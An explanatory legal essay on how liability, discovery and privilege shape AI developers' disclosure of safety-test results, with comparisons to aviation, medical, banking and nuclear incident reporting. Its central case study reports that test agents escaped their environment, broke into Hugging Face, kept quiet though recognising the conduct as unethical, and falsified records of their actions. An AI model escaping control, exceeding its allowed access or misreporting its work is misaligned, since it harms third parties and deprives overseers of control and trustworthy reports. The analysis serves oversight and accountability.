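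In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't disclose the flaw, and told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. Its share price fell after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over those reports, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

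A developer preparing to sell shares should have its safety testers read the draft risk factors, because a lawyer may not know that an event described there as possible already happened in a test last month.

### Why keeping a finding private offers limited protection

If someone sues a developer, they can use discovery to get its unpublished tests and staff emails about them. The jury in the Pinto case saw crash tests that Ford had never published. Judges can limit requests that are too broad, and they often restrict who may see trade secrets. They could do the same for weapons details. But these restrictions usually keep a document from the public while still letting the other side's lawyers see it.

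Developers may have to hand over very large amounts of data in a lawsuit. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, judges ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

Plaintiffs can then use evidence from one case in another. The Raine complaint quotes a hearing in the copyright litigation about how OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests. Lines's complaint quotes testimony from Elon Musk's suit against Altman, including former executive Mira Murati's claim that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review.

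A nondisclosure agreement won't keep an outside evaluator's work out of court, because an injured person's lawyers can subpoena the evaluator. They could be very interested in the private reports that METR wrote for four developers, and in the confidential risk summaries that developers send to California. The state exempts those summaries from public records requests, but the exemption doesn't clearly stop a plaintiff from asking the developer for its own copies.

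#### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that the privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. An engineer may not have to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about a failed test, but she would have to say whether the test failed. Copying a lawyer on an email doesn't make an ordinary test report privileged.

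A related rule protects material prepared because of a lawsuit. Capital One tried to use it after a hacker stole data on about 100 million people in 2019. The bank's law firm arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work. The bank first paid Mandiant from a budget for business expenses, and shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because Mandiant would have written a very similar one even without the threat of a lawsuit.

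Most safety tests are hard to protect under attorney-client privilege because developers run them to decide whether to release a model, rather than to get legal advice. A developer that wants legal advice about a result should ask for it in a separate memo and treat the test report as an ordinary business record.

A company can also lose privilege if it used its lawyers' advice to further a crime or fraud. The District of Columbia sued Meta for allegedly misleading the public about harm to young users. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a trial judge in the District, found enough evidence to apply this exception to some of Meta's communications about its research on teenagers. Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their findings to reduce the company's legal exposure. Meta disagreed with the ruling, called the discussions routine and said it hadn't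 deleted or destroyed any research.

The judge didn't decide that Meta had committed fraud, and other courts don't have to follow her. A lawyer can still correct a researcher who writes "illegal" when he means "unpopular". But a developer takes a serious risk if its lawyers tell researchers to remove an accurate finding while the company reassures the public about the same danger.

Companies have also asked courts for a privilege for honest self-criticism, arguing that people won't investigate their own mistakes if opponents can read the results. A federal court in Washington, D.C. accepted this argument in 1970 for a hospital's reviews of patient care, but most courts have since rejected the privilege or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a ship's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies had plenty of other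 reasons to conduct them, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow. Some industries have persuaded legislators to protect their safety reports by law, but AI developers have no such general protection.

#### Deleting the evidence

Once a developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to keep relevant records. If it deletes electronic files to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they would have hurt its case. Quinn Emanuel points out that logs made as events happen can be powerful evidence in trade secret cases, because they are hard to fake and don't depend on a witness's credibility. Test logs can be powerful evidence for the same reasons, and they may help a developer as much as its opponent.

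The duty can also apply to outside testers. The hypothetical researcher planned to delete the dangerous answers she no longer needed, but if a developer threatens to sue her or she receives a subpoena, she should stop deleting them and ask her lawyer how to store them safely.

### The EU's new product liability rules

American-style discovery is unusual in much of Europe, where an injured person may never see a company's internal tests. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will change this for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and lets people claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm without proving that the company was careless.

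Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in Germany in March 2027, and a user says that it caused her a mental breakdown.

1. She shows the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her conversations and medical records.
2. At her request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, which could include unpublished tests. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
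3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The developer can try to prove otherwise.
4. If she still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that she shows they are likely.

A court must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. It isn't clear yet which of the AI Act's duties count as such requirements.

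The directive is more lenient than California law about later improvements. A product isn't defective merely because the company later released a better version or an update. A developer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries can limit this defense. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter, so outsiders' published findings can defeat the defense. If the hypothetical researcher's report is online in February, a developer will struggle to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable in March.

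The directive doesn't cover models already on the market, but substantially modifying one after the deadline may bring it under the new rules. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

### Does liability make developers test less?

A jury can use a bad test result as a reason to punish a developer, so skipping the test might seem safer. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in 1997 that American law rewarded chemical companies for not testing their products. Victims usually had to prove that a chemical made them ill, and they often couldn't if nobody had studied it.

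The argument is weaker for chatbots. A family with a full record of its son's conversations doesn't need the developer's tests to show what the chatbot told him. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI also treat too little testing as wrongdoing in itself. The Raines, Lines and Florida all allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned GPT-4o tests into about a week. Lines also alleges that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it published research on the subject in March 2025. A developer that stopped testing would make accusations like these easier to prove.

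In a 2012 model by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, requiring a company to publish whatever it learns about its product's risks makes it investigate less, because it can't keep bad findings to itself. This happens if the company isn't liable for harm, or is liable only for carelessness. It doesn't happen under strict liability, because the company pays for the harm anyway and gains nothing by hiding the risk. Real companies don't always pay, since many victims never sue and others lose, so some temptation to avoid testing probably remains.

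Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers tended to spend more on research and development when their liability costs were moderate, and less when those costs were very high. They measured research spending in general, not spending on safety testing.

There is stronger evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write down. For a 2023 article, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, and sometimes not to write a final report at all, because a court might order the company to hand over the documents. This made it harder for companies to learn from a breach. The Meta ruling describes similar advice about research on teenagers.

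OpenAI's behavior after the Raine suit suggests otherwise. Two months after the family sued, the company published the estimates of users in distress that Lines's lawyers later quoted, along with the embarrassing 27% score. But it announced at the same time that its newest model was much better, so this doesn't show that it would publish a bad result it hadn't fixed.

On this evidence, I think liability is more likely to make developers write vaguely about their results than to stop them from testing. That still does harm, because a problem mentioned only on the phone may never reach the engineer who could fix it. California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and New York will too from January 1, 2027, which makes it harder to leave those results unrecorded. No such rule covers most tests for self-harm or delusions, which are the subjects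 of many current lawsuits.

A developer can lower its legal risk without hiding anything by recording what it did about each bad result. "The model failed 27 of 100 self-harm tests" looks terrible on its own, so the record should also include who reviewed the result, what they changed, how the model scored on a retest, and why they thought it was safe enough to release. Better records won't solve the problem if nobody can honestly explain why the model was safe enough to release.

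## Following one case: OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Over the next six weeks, the company published an admission, a conference talk and a long report, and it let outside researchers publish a report of their own. A nonprofit has since quoted these documents in a lawsuit against OpenAI, but the company would have faced some of the same legal trouble even if it had published much less.

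### What came out, and when

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Its notice described the model responsible as "still not known", according to *Deviant Machines* (2026).

OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On July 20 it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

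At the Black Hat security conference on August 5, OpenAI staff described the incident and showed some of the messages the agents had left for each other. On August 26 the company published a 37-page report. The same day METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested.

OpenAI admitted in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents, and it contained no code or real messages, only a hypothetical example of a message. Hugging Face's account, published on July 29, was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems.

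Leaving out the real messages protected very little, because OpenAI had already shown some of them to a conference audience. Leaving out the instructions matters more, because without them readers can't judge how far OpenAI's wording encouraged the agents to cheat on the test.

### What METR was allowed to check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a much shorter period than OpenAI's report. OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records METR read were from July 7 or later. METR didn't examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and fixes. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so its findings don't confirm the company's account.

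OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly braces so that readers could distinguish them from direct quotations. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

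On the first page, METR states that apart from the redactions it mentions, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI had agreed to look for wording to describe each redaction. If they couldn't agree on the wording for an important one, METR could warn readers on the first page that important information was missing. Other evaluators should copy this arrangement, because it lets them warn readers of an important omission without revealing what was omitted.

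METR also disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this worry affected their decisions about drafting and redactions. No redaction clause can fix that conflict. The staff stand by their conclusions.

Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for publishing the logs. He is right that the scope was narrow. But the original plan was for two days, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back, the second time to give them more data after they pointed out gaps.

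### What state and federal officials demanded

The 15 state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on August 3 wanted an explanation, and they also asked the company to preserve its internal messages and model logs, protect employees who reported problems, and stop such tests until it could contain the models (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*).

Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena, announced on August 24, two days before the reports came out (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The office is investigating whether OpenAI violated consumer protection laws, including the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. As in the states' suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI's past statements about safety may matter more to this investigation than the break-in itself.

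Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Casar had sent his first letter on August 10, and OpenAI's reply of August 31 mostly referred him to material that was already public. On September 2 he listed what it still hadn't answered, including:

- how many times its models had reached the internet from a test or training environment without permission;
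- how it had classified the models under its own safety framework before the tests began;
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident.

A company doesn't have to answer a letter from a member of Congress, but Alabama can ask a court to enforce its subpoena and may get documents that OpenAI has refused to publish.

### The lawsuit over the break-in

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first public case that tries to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI systems, according to CNBC reporting cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

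LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the state's counterpart to the CFAA. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without permission, or to cause someone else to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also accuses OpenAI of using Hugging Face's data without permission and of introducing a "computer contaminant" (harmful code).

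Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under that Act, and Hugging Face hasn't sued. LASST instead relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it violates another law. The law also covers unfair practices, and LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. The four advocacy groups that sued five developers in November used the same law.

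LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages, which a private plaintiff can't win under the Unfair Competition Law. Judges are often reluctant to issue an order that only tells a defendant to obey the law, but an injunction would let LASST ask the judge to hold OpenAI in contempt if such unauthorized access happened again. To show that it might, LASST cites other incidents that came to light after July, including some involving Australian government websites.

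#### Did OpenAI "knowingly" break in?

OpenAI's best defense is probably that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. Against that, LASST alleges both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reported. Willful blindness usually means that someone strongly suspected something and deliberately avoided finding out.

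Both arguments depend heavily on what OpenAI and METR published:

| What LASST alleges | Where it comes from | How it helps LASST |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop high-risk hacking | OpenAI's account of the test | Suggests that the company chose to take the risk |
| The agents gained administrator-level access to Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours | OpenAI's technical report | Shows how serious the break-in was |
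| Some agents recognized that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and agents didn't try to tell a human | METR's report | Supports the claim that the agents acted knowingly |
| One agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" | An OpenAI blog post | Supports the same claim |
| LASST's staff spent dozens of hours responding to the incident | LASST itself | Supports its right to sue |

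The legal value of the quotations from the agents is uncertain. Courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's, but no court appears to have decided whether to treat an AI agent's knowledge the same way.

The dates may help LASST more, because they concern what people at the company knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, a few days before the break-in. Casar, citing the published reports, wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. This evidence could still show carelessness rather than willful blindness, since staff may have thought they had fixed the problem.

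OpenAI's lawyers could also cite METR's own caveats to challenge its findings. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to analyze them and warned that the agents had made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. The lawyers may be reluctant to raise this, because they would be telling a judge that their client's model is unreliable.

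#### The rule against blaming the AI

LASST, like Lines, cites the California law that bars arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect in January 2026, and LASST says the law makes OpenAI responsible for its agents.

The rule gives LASST limited help. It removes one defense, but LASST still has to prove every part of its claim, including knowledge. OpenAI can argue that it didn't know without blaming the AI, and the law expressly lets defendants present evidence about whether they could have foreseen the harm. The rule is also limited to cases where AI allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's, so OpenAI may argue that the rule doesn't apply.

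#### Can LASST sue over a break-in at another company?

A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. If that doesn't count as such a loss, LASST could lose before a judge considers anything else.

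That may be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The state's Supreme Court held that diverted staff time can count as a loss if the organization spent it on its existing mission and not on preparing to sue. OpenAI can argue that LASST's briefings were its ordinary work, or the first stage of the lawsuit.

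Federal courts are stricter about standing (the right to sue). In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an advocacy group can't "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something. This probably made state court more attractive to LASST.

OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". The court doesn't appear to have ruled on anything yet.

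### The European Commission's questions

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model broke into three organizations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had already examined documents that both companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

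On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI may also point out that the break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission's power to fine developers took effect.

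METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. If Sol was already on sale in the EU during the tests, OpenAI would find it harder to describe everything as pre-release research, which could weaken its case for the exemption.

### What silence would have changed

Hugging Face had already told the public about the break-in but had not said who was behind it. If OpenAI had stayed silent on July 21, the attorneys general might not have known whom to write to, and LASST might not have known whom to sue. Silence could have protected OpenAI for as long as its role stayed secret.

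Keeping the incident secret would have been dangerous for OpenAI. Hugging Face was still investigating and might have traced the attack, and any OpenAI employee who knew could have reported it. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data, and continuing to present itself that way after July 20 would have misled the victim. Uber's former security chief was convicted for covering up a hack that other people had carried out.

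OpenAI might also have broken California's SB 53 by staying silent, because the law requires developers to report some cases of a model deceiving them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. Officials could disagree about whether that was serious enough to require a report, but a developer that stays silent risks them deciding that it was.

If OpenAI had published nothing more after admitting responsibility in July, it would still have faced any liability for the break-in, and Hugging Face could still have sued. The attorneys general sent their letter and Alabama issued its subpoena before either of the August reports came out. LASST could also have filed a basic version of its suit, because OpenAI had already acknowledged that its models carried out the break-in and that it had reduced the usual safeguards.

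The reports mainly added evidence of what the agents were thinking and of the warnings OpenAI had missed. LASST could have asked for this evidence in discovery, but only if its case survived OpenAI's first attempt to have it thrown out. At that stage a judge looks mostly at what the complaint alleges, so published details are especially useful to a plaintiff early on. I think this is the largest legal disadvantage of the August reports for OpenAI, though a fairly modest one. The reports also give OpenAI an early, detailed account of when it learned about the break-in, which is central to its defense.

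A report can also create new liability if it is false or misleading. Nobody appears to have sued OpenAI over the accuracy of its incident reports, but Casar complained that the attack was "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested". A developer can reduce this risk in its first announcement by dating each fact and listing what it hasn't established yet. On July 16, for example, Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model was responsible.

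## Comparing the rules of aviation, medicine, banking and nuclear power

OpenAI largely chose what to tell the public about the Hugging Face break-in, and a nonprofit then quoted the company's account in a lawsuit. An airline or a nuclear plant must notify the government after a serious accident, but US law keeps certain accident reports out of suits for damages. Medicine and banking balance disclosure and legal protection differently, and several groups want to copy parts of these systems for AI.

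The main US arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who sees the report | What becomes public | Can anyone use it against the reporter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | Anyone, voluntarily | NASA | A selection, without names | The regulator can't, unless the report describes a crime or an accident |
| Aircraft accident investigations | Aircraft operators, by law | The accident board | The board's findings and much of the evidence | Not the board's own report, in a suit for damages |
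| Hospitals' analysis of errors | Hospitals and doctors, voluntarily | A patient safety organization | Combined data without names | Almost never |
| Clinical trial results | Whoever runs the trial, by law in most cases | Everyone | A summary of the results | Yes |
| Medical device failures | Manufacturers and hospitals, by law | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Most reports, without patients' names | Yes for manufacturers. Private plaintiffs can use a hospital's report only if the hospital knew it was false |
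| Bank stress tests | Large banks, by law | The Federal Reserve | Each bank's results | Yes, a poor result can limit dividends |
| Bank examinations | Banks, by law | The bank and its supervisors | Very little, except formal penalties | Supervisors can punish the bank, but outsiders rarely get the documents |
| Nuclear event notices | Reactor operators, by law | The nuclear regulator | Most notices and follow-up reports | The regulator can punish the operator, but plaintiffs can't use the reports as evidence in a suit for damages |
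| Nuclear peer reviews | Reactor operators, through an industry body | The industry body, the plant and the regulator | Almost nothing | The industry's insurer can charge the plant more |

### Telling NASA about a mistake

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

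The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA a form describing what happened. NASA returns the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it as a receipt and keeps no copy of the strip. Its analysts remove other identifying details, alert anyone who can fix an urgent hazard, and publish some of the reports in a searchable database.

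The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone. It can still learn about the pilot's mistake in another way, such as from radar. In that case, under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may record a violation but won't fine her or suspend her license if:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the violation involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly;
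- the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. For airlines, the FAA's *AC 120-66C* describes a separate policy of forgoing enforcement against a company that finds its own violation, discloses it to the agency and acts promptly.

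People in aviation clearly trust NASA's system. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has issued over 8,150 alerts, but NASA calls the number of crashes it has prevented "unknowable".

NASA's similar system for railroads has done much worse. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and that some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA is the neutral recipient of reports in both systems, so neutrality alone wasn't enough to make the railroad system work.

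### The warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), described what the agency had learned about earlier warnings.

In less than five years, pilots had used airlines' own reporting programs to file 85 reports of close calls there between helicopters and airplanes, or about 18 a year. Position data showed that helicopters and airplanes came within a nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Many of those encounters were probably routine, but helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airplanes five or six times a month. Other reporting systems held more reports, but pilots probably left many of even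 the closest encounters unreported.

The FAA had enough information to act anyway. Local controllers had been proposing to move the helicopter route since a near-collision in 2013. An automated FAA system produced 874 preliminary risk reports about the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. An NTSB staff member told the board that FAA managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

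Confidential reporting can reveal a danger, but it doesn't make anyone fix it. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA set objective criteria for when aircraft are too close and record those encounters in a public database.

### Accident reports that stay out of court

The NTSB investigates crashes and publishes its conclusions, but it can't fine anyone. Federal law bars people who sue for damages over an accident from using any part of the board's report as evidence. Airlines and manufacturers help with the investigations, and they would have more reason to hold back if the board's conclusions could decide a lawsuit against them.

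Victims can still interview witnesses, hire experts and demand the airline's records. The law firm Cranfill Sumner explains in *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* that courts exclude the NTSB's opinion on the cause of an accident but may admit factual material. An expert can't simply repeat the NTSB's conclusions. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

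### Medicine's private analysis and public results

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 to encourage the reporting and analysis of medical errors, according to HHS. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, a government-listed body that studies such reports from many hospitals. The U.S. Code then keeps that analysis out of lawsuits and professional discipline, with a narrow exception for criminal cases. The patient can still get her medical records, so her lawyers can find out what happened without seeing the hospital's later analysis of the cause.

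Hospitals can't use the Act to keep every record secret. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that incident reports required by state law didn't become privileged just because the hospital had also put them in its patient safety system.

Hospitals' internal reporting has improved since the Act, but it is still poor. The health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals had missed 86% of the cases in which care harmed a Medicare patient, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026). In the 2025 report, the figure was 49%. That figure came from surveys about 266 cases, and it was unclear whether hospitals had recorded another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Neither report shows that the privilege caused the improvement.

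HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that events often went unrecorded because staff didn't count them as harm or because recording them wasn't standard practice. Fear of lawsuits wasn't the main explanation the hospitals gave. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. Compulsory reporting to outside authorities also worked poorly. In the same sample, hospitals reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events they were required to report, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

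Clinical trial rules require much more public disclosure because companies used to withhold bad results. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with what had appeared in journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a form that made the drug look effective.

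A 2007 law requires most sponsors to register their trials and post a summary of the results online, usually within a year of collecting the main data. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of 4,209 trials, and had posted them at all for 64%. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but hadn't yet fined anyone. Still, the register let outsiders see which results were missing.

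Device manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. The FDA puts most of these reports in a searchable database. In 1986, before hospitals had to report device failures, government auditors estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Everhart and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers filed about 71% of recent reports on time and filed 9% over six months after learning of the event.

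The FDA also let manufacturers report device failures through a program that kept the reports out of the public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had sent at least 1.1 million reports this way since 2016. The FDA ended the program and released the old reports.

### Banking's public tests and secret ratings

In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a deeper recession. It published each bank's result and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) found that investors had already guessed which banks were short of capital but learned from the tests how large the shortfalls were. A law passed in 2010 made the tests regular.

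The same banks also get private ratings from 1 to 5 for things like management quality and their ability to meet withdrawals. A bank generally can't publish its own rating, partly because news of a bad one could lead customers to withdraw their money, and a bank that might have recovered could fail.

Some examiners work on site at the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic's embedded evaluators, they have a legal right to see records, and obstructing them is a crime. A bank can also show its supervisor confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else, whereas an AI developer that shows such advice to an outside evaluator may lose that right.

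Secret supervision failed at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough, and customers couldn't see the warnings. Examiners can also grow too close to the banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found its staff too deferential to the firms they supervised.

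It is hard to measure whether secrecy makes banks more candid, because no comparable group of American banks has public ratings.

### Nuclear power's two sets of reports

A US reactor operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of serious events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. The NRC posts most of these notices online, and the operator usually follows up with a longer public report within 60 days. The NRC can use both to punish the operator, but section 190 of the Atomic Energy Act bars the use of an operator's required incident report as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the incident.

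The industry also inspects itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The owners have a strong reason to pressure a careless owner, because one bad accident could turn the public against every reactor.

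INPO has fought to keep its work private. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a public interest group requested safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the regulator. A federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO didn't normally release such reports to the public.

Reactors have become more reliable since then. In 2010 INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO.

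Neither system prevented a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's operator had given the NRC misleading information about its inspections of the lid and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

### What AI would need to copy these systems

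#### A recipient that people trust

The technology companies behind the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) modeled it on NASA's system, but no body comparable to NASA runs it. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects that SAFE relies on participating organizations and admits governments only as "non-controlling observers". He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default.

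The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't regulate AI companies, is one candidate to collect voluntary reports. Wei and Heim mention bills in Congress that would have it set up or explore such reporting. But its AI testing center was reportedly told in June to stop publishing findings, so a law would need to guarantee that lessons from the reports are published.

Wei and Heim point out that labor unions help run some aviation reporting programs, whereas AI companies have almost no unions. AI developers also compete over technical details that an incident report might reveal.

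#### A statute

The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it is the agency that would punish her. No AI regulator could make the same promise on behalf of 50 state attorneys general and every private plaintiff. Protecting a developer from all of them would take an act of Congress, which would not bind the European Commission.

The act's wording would matter a great deal. If the NTSB's rule had applied to an official investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face couldn't have used the investigators' report in a suit for damages. LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, might have been able to use it because it wants only an injunction. The rule wouldn't have protected OpenAI's own report. In a damages suit, the nuclear rule would also have protected a report that OpenAI was required to file.

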